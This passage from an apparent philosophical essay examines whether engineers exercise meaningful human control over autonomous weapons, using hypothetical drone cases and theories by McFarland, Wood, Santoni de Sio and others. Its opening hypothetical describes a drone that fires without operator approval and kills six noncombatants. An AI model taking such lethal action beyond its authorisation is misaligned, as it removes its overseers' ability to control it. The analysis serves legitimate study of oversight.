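Her earlier essay for the Modern War Institute opens with an invented case that shows why she looks beyond the operator. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. With one second left, and the operator still deliberating, the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants. Asking only whether the operator had control would overlook the planner who had authorised the drone to strike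 in remote areas and the designer who must have built it so that it could fire without an answer. That designer had more influence over the deaths than the operator did.

The case also shows that the number of human judgements involved is weak evidence of control. The designer and the planner had each made one, and the operator was in the middle of making another, but the drone still killed six people whom nobody had decided to kill. Similarly, in the pickup case, the engineers understood the scores and the commander knew the road, but nobody considered the pipe. Trabucco, who had already declined to say that the stages add up to meaningful control, warns in her summary of the series against assuming that control exists "when, in practice, it may not". Her scheme is most useful for identifying where people could build in control.

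### Whether anyone specified what the software learned

If a weapon follows hand-written rules, people have plainly specified what it does. The pickup drone is a less straightforward case because it scores vehicles by a rule learned in training. McFarland counts this as human control too. He argues that instructions can lay down fixed steps or describe a process by which the weapon learns, and that human-written software determines the behaviour in both cases.

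However, people can determine a result without specifying it. The designer of a lottery machine determines exactly how it draws the numbers but doesn't specify who wins. Unlike that designer, the drone's engineers hoped for a particular result when they chose the photographs. But they specified a procedure for arriving at a rule, and such a procedure can produce a rule that nobody intended, as when the radar-image network learned from the ground around vehicles. The premise about carrying out a specified process is convincing only if people specified the rule itself.

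A reader asked in the comments under the ICRC blog post how programmers could still have control once a machine had learned things they could not anticipate. Someone, apparently McFarland, conceded in an unsigned reply that developers would have to constrain in advance what a weapon could learn. They would also need to validate and verify the learning parts of the software, like any other program, to be sure that nothing undesirable could result. The reply listed questions that lacked full answers, including whether developers must foresee every change in behaviour or only keep behaviour within acceptable limits, and whether each significant new behaviour needs its own legal review or lawyers should review the learning process once. The respondent acknowledged that the answers "could, as you say, change the debate".

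In the post, software counted as human control because people wrote it, but in this reply from the comments, learned behaviour counts if people have checked that it stays within limits. That is a much more demanding condition and a better one. How far engineers can meet it depends on the limit. They can verify that the drone will not fire outside a given square on the map or after a given hour, because the software can measure position and time directly. They cannot verify "attack only military vehicles" in the same way, because the drone can identify military vehicles only by the scores that training produced. The engineers can only test those scores on labelled examples, which mislead them if the labels are wrong, as with the police pickups.

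Another commenter asked what was "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations and if everything goes to plan. The reply was that one has to judge the combined effect of every form of control on the weapon, including live inputs and encoded instructions. Nobody in the thread answered a further question about whether a programmer's decision to create a certain software architecture corresponds to the later assessment that a particular object is a military objective. For a learned recogniser the correspondence is loose, because the programmer decided how the drone would learn to assess trucks but did not assess any truck.

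Learning that continues after launch is even harder to treat as advance control. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they escape human control, but he excludes weapons that can learn in the field. He calls it a crucial assumption that humans keep ultimate control over a weapon's programs, and he thinks these weapons don't meet it. Critics of advance control could therefore agree with Wood that engineers do not control what a weapon learns after launch.

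#### Weapons that interpret their orders

General-purpose AI agents are harder to reconcile with the premise than learned recognition is. Suppose the army replaces the drone's four classes and its threshold with an AI model that takes orders in ordinary language. The commander writes, "Stop vehicles that are bringing weapons to the bridge, and avoid harming civilians." The model uses the tarpaulin, the time of day and the direction of travel to determine that the order covers the pickup. No engineer defined an armed pickup, and the company that trained the model may have intended it for office work.

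The model's parameters and inputs still produce the output, so in that sense software determines the behaviour. But nobody decided in advance that the words of the order applied to this truck. McFarland contrasts a human decision made live with a decision process that people specified earlier. Here, people specified little more than that the machine should work out what the order means, so they made hardly any of the decision in advance.

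A defender could say that commanders have always given orders in ordinary language, and that people still say a good commander controls the troops. The comparison is fair, but it depends on soldiers being able to understand an order, question it and answer for how they carried it out. Robillard would ask whether the model is an agent in that sense, able to respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility. If it isn't, he would trace its behaviour back to people as before. His either-or may hold for responsibility, but it doesn't hold for control, because a machine that interprets its orders leaves its makers with less control over the outcome whether or not it is a moral agent.

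A weapon run by a model that interprets orders could also shift control towards the commander, who could revise an order in a sentence or ask the model how it had interpreted it. Its engineers would decide much less about what counts as a target than the engineers of a fixed classifier do. Their firmest remaining influence would come from limits outside the model, such as a boundary on the map or a lock that keeps the weapon from firing until a person confirms. Those limits are a better basis for engineers to claim control over the weapon than having built the model.

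### Causing an outcome and controlling it

Like the people who built the road, the contractors who mislabelled the police pickups did not control the drone. Their mistake caused the later attacks, and different labels would have prevented most of those attacks, but the contractors did not know that anything depended on the labels. To control something, a person needs some power over it, some idea of how that power works and a chance to use it for a purpose. Engineers have a great deal of power over the drone, but their knowledge is uneven. They know how it scores their test images, but much less about what it will encounter.

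Wood proposes a demanding test. People control a system if they understand it well enough to reasonably foresee its effects, and know how to set limits that narrow the range of possible effects. He calls a system that meets the test "will-extending", because it carries out what its user wants. A "will-offloading" system makes it tempting for people to stop deciding. His main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst, who may come to approve them without thinking. So people can have more control over a drone that no one is watching than over a target recommendation that an analyst approves.

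Wood accepts that people can control a weapon and still make mistakes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade even if it also kills a civilian inside. Wood argues that people control the actions and processes they set in motion but never fully control the outcomes. This helps the engineers' case, since they too set a process in motion.

But Wood takes the point too far with another example. He writes that a person who fires blindly into the air has no meaningful control over where each bullet lands but "very clearly" has meaningful control over the weapon, and is exercising it criminally. This is hard to reconcile with his own demand for reasonable foresight. If the blind shooter has meaningful control, the standard rules out almost nothing, and engineers could meet it by releasing barely tested software. Article 36 added the word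 "meaningful" to exclude that kind of control.

How much foresight is enough depends on why people want human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) start from the main arguments against autonomous weapons, which are that they could not comply with the law, would leave no one accountable and offend human dignity. They use these objections to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control. By that method, an engineer's careful choice of threshold does much to answer the legal objection, because it changes how many civilians the weapon hits. It does little to answer the objection that no human being considered the person in the truck.

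### Designing for control and controlling by design

Wood illustrates control in advance with the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and it runs the heating and cooling without him. He thinks he would still control a smarter thermostat that estimated how warm he felt and learned to do it better. If it chilled the room when a colleague with a medical condition visited, the fault would be his for not thinking ahead.

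The example is persuasive, but it shows that Wood, rather than the thermostat's manufacturer, controls the temperature of his office. The engineers made a device that lets him control it, and they did this well if the dial does what he expects. Most of what people praise as human control in weapon design likewise helps somebody else exercise control. Examples are a clear screen, a cancel button that works in time and a manual that explains the conditions in which the software fails. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) is about the equipment on which such control depends.

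Engineers exercise control through design when they fix something that the user cannot change. If the manufacturer had locked the thermostat at 72 degrees, it would make sense to say that its engineers controlled the temperature, and Wood could only switch the thermostat off. The drone's engineers fixed the 0.90 threshold and the list of four classes in the same way. On these points, their intentions governed the drone directly, and the commander's views about the right threshold for that road had no effect.

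The two can conflict, because engineers no longer control a setting once they hand it to the unit. Wood's example of an anti-tank weapon shows how much they can hand over. Its radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The people deploying it can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are indoors. They can switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank may produce no signal, or require all the sensors to agree where traffic is mixed. They can also raise the confidence it needs before firing and load a list of markings that it must not attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. Wood thinks that meaningful control requires people only in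 the policy loop, by which he means the people who deploy the weapon.

Wood accepts that control can be exercised in advance, but only by a person who knows the mission and chooses the settings to suit it. He therefore implies that McFarland's conclusion doesn't apply to the engineers, who have to provide the settings and describe accurately what they do. If the drone's makers wrongly tell the army that 0.90 means nine correct attacks out of ten, a commander who relies on that figure doesn't have the control they think they have.

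Engineers have a stronger claim to control when they make certain actions impossible. Wood points out that a weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. Such limits work without anyone having to recognise anything, even in places the designers never imagined. Roff mentions a military distinction between "positive control", the assurance that forces will carry out authoritative instructions, and "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use. Designers can build in much of the negative control, but for positive control over the strike on a particular truck they depend on people who come later, because their rule has to be applied in circumstances they did not see.

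McFarland's later work also moves towards designing for control. *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 article, separates the direct handling of a weapon, such as aiming and pulling a trigger, from the much wider system of reviews, training and rules by which states govern force. Autonomy displaces people from the direct handling. The law does not specify how much of it they must keep, but it places duties on people, some of them expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". McFarland infers that these people must retain the practical ability to do what the law requires, with enough information about the attack and the weapon, and enough power to affect the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change.

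This is consistent with the 2018 post, which never said that software could meet every duty. But it makes the engineers' contribution look different. The drone's programmers did not plan or decide on the attack on the road, in the ordinary sense of those words. McFarland's legal minimum requires them to leave the commander able to comply. He describes the commander's remaining task as managing risk, including the risk of a "runaway failure" that no one can interrupt. He wants both developers and operators to weigh how far a person could step in. A programmer who sealed the threshold with the best intentions might have made the commander's task harder.

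In their discussion of transparency, Roff and Moyes give another reason to prefer adjustable weapons. A user's goals may change with the situation, and human control then requires the system to follow the new goal. Engineers who have moved on to another project cannot revise their intentions for the drone while it is flying, but they can build it to accept a revision from someone else.

### What official texts ask of designers

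Governments have mostly written about designing weapons for human control. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States described the aim as machines that help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It also distinguished judgement from control. An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement, for example by reflexively approving each strike it recommends. Under the paper's standard, the engineers' intentions do not count. If the drone's programmers thought that any pickup with a covered load was a legitimate target and the commander did not, the software would fail the standard because it carried out the programmers' intentions instead of the commander's.

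The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, follows the same pattern. Wood quotes its requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To that end, a system must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on its status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Each of these requirements is an instruction to designers about what other people must be able to do.

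The directive does not require anyone to act at the moment of the strike. A participant in its revision, writing in War on the Rocks, says it is a myth that the policy requires a human in the loop for tactical uses of force, or that it prohibits autonomous weapons. Commanders may therefore exercise their judgement beforehand, when they choose the mission and its limits. The policy allows for control in advance, as McFarland and Wood do, but the judgement it protects is the commander's or the operator's.

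The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by "a human operator", and the 2023 version omits the word "human". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this changes the definition, while the analyst Paul Scharre thinks the core of the definition is the same. The difference would matter in practice if software could ever count as an operator, because a weapon controlled by another program might then fall outside the definition. Someone might try to support that reading with McFarland's remark that a weapon's control system plays the role of operator "to some extent". Either way, the directive still requires human judgement.

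The United Nations expert group's call for control across a weapon's whole life cycle comes closest to recognising control by design. A state could read that call as credit for whatever its engineers decided, but the more specific provisions of the group's 2025 rolling text, which Wood also quotes, weigh against that reading. They require the effects of an autonomous weapon to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use", and require armed forces to operate it under a responsible chain of command. Engineers would have to do most of the work of making a weapon predictable and explainable, but a programmer who chose an excellent threshold would not have met the requirement if the commander could not understand it.

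## The tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful control

Official texts mostly treat engineers as helping someone else to have control. The main philosophical theory of meaningful human control gives them a larger role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person, who may be a designer or programmer, can control a weapon's behaviour from far away and long beforehand. They wrote their conditions as requirements that engineers could build to, in the spirit of value-sensitive design, a method that brings the values of those affected into a technology from the start.

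### Guidance control

The theory comes from the debate about free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people need "guidance control" over an action to be morally responsible for it. A person has guidance control if the process that led to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own. People can have this control without escaping the causes that act on them.

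A mechanism responds to reasons if, across a broad enough range of situations, it would recognise a strong reason to act or hold back and produce the matching behaviour. Phobias can prevent this. A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs rescuing, know that helping is right and still be unable to go outside.

The requirement of ownership excludes people who act under brainwashing or hidden manipulation. People own a mechanism when they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may blame or praise them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result because they knowingly chose a random procedure.

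Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their idea to machines by treating a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as some philosophers treat a notebook as part of its owner's memory. They then ask whether the whole system of people, software and procedures responds to reasons, and whether it belongs to anyone.

### The two conditions

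The tracking condition replaces responsiveness to reasons. It requires a system under meaningful human control to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate the person from the effect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "responsive" with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth. A responsive system would register children at the target if there were any, and would not if there were none. One of their examples is a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of photographs. It gave correct answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Shaya's radar network had the same fault, because it relied partly on the ground around the vehicles.

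A weapon must respond to the relevant people's moral reasons as well as to the facts. If those people came to have good reason not to attack, the weapon's behaviour would have to change.

The tracing condition, which replaces ownership, requires "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

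The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action when they crash but chose to drink knowing they would drive. Responsibility traces back to that choice. The legal scholar Marta Bo also applies this idea to programmers in criminal law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing from a person's own earlier choices to those of other people. For example, a pilot relies on the engineers and inspectors behind an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. If the pilot fails through no fault of their own, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

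An engineer can satisfy the tracing condition because of the words "design history," but it is less clear how much the engineer must understand. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether the person needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the theory leaves this vague so that it can fit different fields. For the drone, knowing its typical success rate would not be enough, and nobody can read its learned rule. The engineer needs to know how it behaves under particular conditions, such as how it treats a covered load and how many of its attacks will hit civilians in a given mix of traffic.

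### The drone and the pickup

Suppose the truck was carrying irrigation pipe. The drone would have fired whether the tarpaulin covered pipe or a machine gun, because it could not distinguish between them. It therefore failed to track the most important fact in this engagement, which was whether the truck carried a weapon.

One failure does not settle whether the drone meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems, and say that people may have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. With its original threshold, the drone might be reliable enough in the desert of the worked example, but it clearly would not be on the town road, where most of its attacks hit civilian vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows for this difference, since they propose improving tracking by changing the surroundings, for example by giving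 self-driving cars their own lanes. But the engineers can then gain or lose their share of control because of a commander's choice of road that they never hear about.

The drone also tracks changing reasons poorly. If the militia that owns the armed pickups agreed to a truce halfway through the flight, the commander would no longer have a reason to attack them, but the drone would keep attacking until somebody recalled it.

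The tracing condition is easier to satisfy here. The engineers had never heard of the road, but the condition requires them to understand possible effects, and they could have worked out what the drone would do on a road like it. The condition is harder to satisfy for the mislabelled police pickups, because none of the engineers knew that the drone would attack such vehicles. The team meets it only if the chance to recheck the labels put someone "in a position to understand". If that phrase covers everything an engineer could have discovered with enough effort, the condition excludes very few weapons.

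### Three harder cases

A delay between a person's intention and a machine's action does not by itself break tracking. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that steers away from a crater about 14 minutes after somebody on Earth intends it to. That person can form a new intention tomorrow. But if the only engineer who understood how the drone handles covered loads has died, the drone can only go on following the reasons the engineer had when the work ended.

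Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A dead engineer can't prevent anything, so control lapses unless somebody inherits the knowledge and the responsibility. The same goes for living engineers who have moved to another project and no longer follow what happens to the drone. If tracing only had to identify someone to blame, the dead engineer might be enough, since people may reasonably blame a dead architect for a building that collapses.

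Now suppose that the engineer is alive and knows how badly the drone performs in civilian traffic, while the commander thinks a score of 0.93 means 93% certainty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use because they assume the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The two philosophers conclude that nobody meets the tracing condition, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

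This verdict is sensible, but it does not follow from their definition. Any competent weapons programmer can understand that people may blame them for civilian deaths, so these programmers meet the condition as written. They fail only if it requires them to accept responsibility. That stricter reading suits the aim of preventing harm, but it oddly implies that tracing is satisfied if the drone's engineer accepts responsibility, even though the commander is as ignorant as before.

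A defender could reply that the theory also requires the commander to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and requires the engineer not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. If the drone's makers hid the meaning of the score, responsibility for the strike may trace back to them. But they would be responsible for depriving the commander of control, which is different from controlling the strike.

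In the last case, the weapon follows its designers' reasons against its commander's. If the engineers programmed a drone never to fire within 200 metres of a school, it will not carry out the commander's order to destroy a pickup parked beside one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not have to call the drone out of control, since they allow a system to act against its operator's reasons if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, including designers, programmers and legislators.

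The example is appealing because the designers had a good reason. But suppose the manufacturer had secretly lowered the threshold to increase sales, and the drone then attacked trucks that its commander wanted to spare. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. They illustrate this with a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and say this case satisfies both conditions. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer might have meaningful control of the drone, in which case the theory gives engineers the most control where hardly anyone would want them to have it. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that increasing sales is a "relevant" reason, and the definition doesn't specify which reasons are relevant.

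### Whose reasons count

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a scale that orders reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. A driver's intention to brake is close to the act, or proximal. A plan to get home safely is more distant, and social norms and values are more distant still. More distant reasons tend to come earlier and be more complex. They suggest one possible policy, in which the system responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain.

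Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the policy with two drivers. Lucy drives manually through fog, and her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight. John wants to drive past the same accident without helping. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because a duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control. A weapon built on these rules would put the law of armed conflict above a commander's wish to hit a particular truck.

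The engineers' threshold has no clear place on this scale. They set it two years before the strike, which suggests a distant reason, but it is as narrow and specific as an intention to brake. If distance in time decided the matter, an engineer's technical setting could take priority over the judgement of a commander who knows the road, but being set earlier does not justify that priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not claim that their scale resolves such conflicts, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

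Kozlovski's deeper worry is that reasons may not single out one best choice. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny, and thinks it absurd to expect a machine to calculate the answer by weighting each consideration. Setting the drone's threshold is a choice of this kind. In the desert, the stricter setting protects civilians better but lets more military vehicles go, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. A careful person might defend either setting, so a drone with either could count as responsive to reasons. The engineers who picked 0.90 then settled a question that shared reasons had left open, and a commander might have settled it differently.

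In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the theory confuses two meanings of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, such as the belief that it will rain. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the fact that it will rain. Someone who takes an umbrella because they expect rain on a day that stays dry has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because guidance control also concerns them. Addicts act on strong desires but lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have to stop. On this view, the drone should respond to the fact that the object under the tarpaulin is a pipe, even if the commander believes it is a gun.

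Kozlovski replies that ignoring people's actual wishes can also be wrong. A gambler who tells a self-driving car to take him to the casino, where he plans to gamble away a child's college fund, is making a terrible decision, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. This argument is weaker for weapons, because a commander has no comparable freedom to make bad decisions about other people's lives.

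Veluwenkamp's other argument counts more directly against the engineers' claim. Many moral theories hold that at least some normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everyone. If a missile would kill a farmer, the commander, the engineer and everyone else have a reason not to fire it. If the drone holds fire for that reason, it is tracking a reason everyone shares, so its behaviour cannot show whose control it is under. Veluwenkamp concludes that if all normative reasons are of this kind, tracking cannot help identify who is responsible.

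Some supporters of the theory use tracking to identify who is in control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* suggests that if the tracking condition holds, an engineer who developed the software might count as exercising control, and therefore as partly responsible. If Veluwenkamp is right, that inference fails whenever everyone else shares the engineer's reasons.

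He describes three possible responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to a disputed moral theory. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and give up the support of guidance control. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible. An engineer's claim would then rest on what the engineer understood, and the drone's good behaviour would not strengthen it.

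Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a reply based on roles. They write about AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as handling a research-group leader's correspondence. The duty to make time for students belongs to the leader as their supervisor, even if the value behind it matters to everyone, so an agent that respects that duty is tracking her reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

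If roles determine whose reasons a weapon tracks, the drone's engineers can more easily claim control over the drone when it holds fire than when it attacks. An engineer's role plausibly includes a duty to check labels and to make the drone hold fire when its sensors cannot determine what a truck is carrying. It does not give the engineer a reason to destroy a truck for the sake of a military operation, because that reason belongs to the commander.

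### Whether one informed person is enough

One person can satisfy the tracing condition, even in a weapons programme that employs thousands. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, takes it to mean that meaningful control exists as long as the two conditions apply to some of the people involved. On that reading, a conscientious engineer could supply the control that everyone else in the programme lacks.

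Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more cautious, because they present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions. A weapon must meet both to be under meaningful human control, but meeting both does not prove that it is. This weakens the objection, but it also means that nobody who relies on the theory to show that engineers have control can say what else is required.

Later writers partly close this gap by requiring more of the responsible person. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily naming a software engineer or a safety driver would not satisfy tracing, because the responsible person must have suitable training and the system must make it technically feasible for them to act. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, likewise requires knowledgeable people who are able to act. This condition is better, because people who understand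 a weapon but cannot affect it do not control it. But it excludes many engineers whom the original wording admits. The drone's programmers could act on it while they were building it, but they no longer qualify once the army has it and they cannot change or withdraw it, however well they understand it.

### Control or responsibility

In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, Scott Robbins examines the phrase word by word and finds that people use it as if its meaning were clear. He asks which humans need control, and over what. In the drone case, the contractors controlled the labels, the programmer controlled the threshold and the commander controlled the location. Saying that "the system" was under human control hides the possibility that each of them had the control their job required while none of them controlled the strike on the pickup.

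Explaining the engineers' responsibility by their control also risks circularity. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as the kind that makes a person morally responsible for what a system does. If that is all it means, the claim that the engineers had control already includes the claim that they were responsible.

Most of the theory isn't circular. An investigator could test whether the drone responds to changed facts, and what its engineers knew, without first deciding whom to blame. The exception is the requirement that someone understand that others may fairly blame them. Two programmers could have the same knowledge and the same power over the drone, though only one accepts that the deaths it causes could be their fault. The other may be a worse engineer, but has no less control in any ordinary sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that people who expect to be answerable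 are more likely to prevent harm. That is a good reason to want such people in charge of a weapon, but it doesn't make their expectation a form of control.

Baum and colleagues think the main task is to close a control gap by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, and that finding somebody to blame comes second. This emphasis fits engineers' work better, because an engineer can reduce the risk to civilians whether or not anyone would later hold the engineer responsible.

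### Turning the conditions into requirements

Calvert goes furthest in translating the theory for engineers. He draws nine principles from work on weapons, self-driving cars and healthcare, and arranges them into a procedure. A design team lists everyone who can influence the system, from the user to regulators, and traces how each of them exerts control. The team then assesses what these people know and whether they can act on it, and adds backups where the chain of control is weak. In earlier work on self-driving cars, Calvert and others gave each person in the chain a score.

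In this scheme, designers keep a role after delivery through what Calvert calls explicit distal updating, in which people far from the operation deliberately change the system based on how it has performed. For the drone, the manufacturer would need an engineer who monitors its performance in service and can correct or withdraw it. This would also address the case of the engineer who dies. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture, because the relevant reasons have to be defined and validated separately for each system. An army can use his procedure to check that a knowledgeable engineer is in the job, but not to determine whether the drone should treat covered pickups as targets.

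Baum and colleagues concentrate on tracking. Before an AI agent starts work, the person it acts for writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The agenda counts as oversight only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. After the agent has acted, the person inspects what it did and revises the agenda. A drone built this way might refer every covered load to an operator. The engineers would build the mechanism that makes the drone follow the agenda, and the army would write the agenda itself. The method also depends on learning from mistakes, which is much less tolerable when an agent has destroyed a farmer's truck than when it has declined too many meetings with students.

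In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) proposed that designers set explicit moral limits on the situations in which a system may operate, and that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, turns the second idea into the working rule "align accountability with actual control". Under that rule, an army could not hold the drone's programmer accountable for strikes in towns if it gave the programmer no say over where the drone flies.

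Researchers have also begun to measure the conditions, mostly in cars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites researchers who interviewed 103 Tesla users and used tracking and tracing to find gaps between what drivers expected and what their cars did. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Both studies examine drivers. To test the drone's engineers in an equivalent way, researchers would ask them, before delivery, to predict how the drone will treat covered trucks on roads it has not encountered, and then compare their predictions with what it does.

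## Value-sensitive design of autonomous weapons and its critics

The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons, but engineers have to work out which reasons are relevant and how to express them as a threshold. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing that while a design is still easy to change. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it in the early 1990s for ordinary computer systems. Later researchers, several of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed it for autonomous weapons.

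### Friedman's three inquiries

The method starts from the claim that technology is never neutral. Friedman loosely defines a value as something that a person or group considers important in life. A design can favour some people's values over others' even if its makers never discussed those values. The drone's threshold of 0.90 does this, though the programmer who entered the number may never have thought of it as a moral choice.

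Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in a primer on using the method for autonomous weapons, describes three kinds of inquiry. In the conceptual inquiry, designers establish who has a stake in the design, which values matter and what to do when those values conflict. Friedman separates direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect ones, whom it affects and whom designers often ignore. The drone's operators and commander are direct stakeholders, and the man driving the pickup is an indirect one.

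In the empirical inquiry, designers use interviews, focus groups and observation to learn what stakeholders value and what they would give up for it. Designers might discover, for example, that operators read a score of 0.93 as 93% certainty. The technical inquiry examines how a design supports or hinders those values, and how engineers could build them in.

A team is supposed to go back and forth between the three. If tests show that the drone cannot tell what lies under a tarpaulin, the team has to reconsider whether pickups belong on the target list.

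### From "protect civilians" to a threshold

Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the value hierarchy, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's procedure for turning values into design requirements. Designers put a value at the top, translate it into norms, and translate each norm into design requirements. Each norm has to be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. In Verdiesen's example, the value is accountability, one norm is that the weapon's decisions should be transparent, and one requirement is that the weapon can show the sensor images on which an attack was based.

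Suppose the drone's engineers start from "protect civilians". One possible norm is that no more than one attack in ten may hit a civilian vehicle. Another is that the drone may hit no more than one civilian vehicle in ten missions. Both seem reasonable. In the earlier desert example, a threshold of 0.90 satisfies the first norm, because only about 2% of the attacks hit civilian vehicles. It violates the second, because the drone hits one civilian vehicle per mission. To satisfy the second norm, the engineers have to raise the threshold to 0.95. An engineer told only to protect civilians will choose between these norms without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

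On the town road, neither threshold satisfies either norm. The engineers could keep the drone away from towns, or they could adopt a third norm, that it may attack nothing whose military character depends on how people are using it. They would then have to delete "armed pickup" from the list of classes. The drone would not attack the truck with the irrigation pipe unless the software mistook it for something else on the list. It would also spare real armed pickups, and villagers under fire from one might object in the name of the same value. This norm is also not sufficient alone, since the drone could still mistake a bus for a personnel carrier.

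None of these steps is a deduction, and van de Poel doesn't claim they are. He defends the hierarchy because it makes designers' value judgements visible, so that other people can dispute them. This gives some support to the engineers' claim to control, because a team that has argued over the two norms knows what its threshold is for and can explain it to the army. But writing down a requirement doesn't show that the drone will meet it on a road where nobody has tested it.

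### Openings and obstacles

Boshuijzen-van Burken uses the safety catch on a gun to show that design choices have moral content. Some rifles have a separate lever that the shooter must move before firing. Some pistols have the safety built into the trigger, which protects the user and bystanders by preventing accidental shots. But it also removes the delay of moving a lever, which might save the person in front of the gun. Designers therefore have to ask whose values they are serving, as well as which values.

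A well-intended design can also fail because of a single technical setting. Boshuijzen-van Burken regards Zoom's virtual backgrounds as serving equity, because they let people hide their homes and the clues their homes give to their income. But the software needed a certain contrast between a face and its surroundings, and it often erased the faces of people with darker skin. She argues that choices about a weapon's sensors, thresholds, weights and even battery life are ethically relevant in the same way.

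She suggests that designers could draw values from the unusually lively public debate about autonomous weapons, including on social media, and from the AI principles that NATO and several defence ministries have published. Listening is also in designers' own interest, because people may reject a technology whose makers ignored their concerns. These sources are more useful for identifying broad values than for settling details. An engineer could learn from thousands of posts that people care about human dignity and still not know whether to choose 0.90 or 0.95.

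The obstacles she lists are mostly practical:

- Military procurement is slow and doesn't suit a method that needs repeated rounds. The person who did the conceptual work may have another job by the time the engineers need a second round.
- Secrecy and commercial competition limit what designers can discuss with outsiders.
- The debate is so polarised that soldiers and campaigners may refuse to sit at the same table, for fear of how others will label them.
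- People who have never been near a war may answer questions about one very differently from people who have.
- Nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing a system's particular features instead of waiting for a definition.

The first obstacle is serious for the hypothetical drone. Its engineers had moved to other work two years before the strike, and their inquiry into values would have been out of date as soon as the local police started driving pickups.

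### Verdiesen's studies

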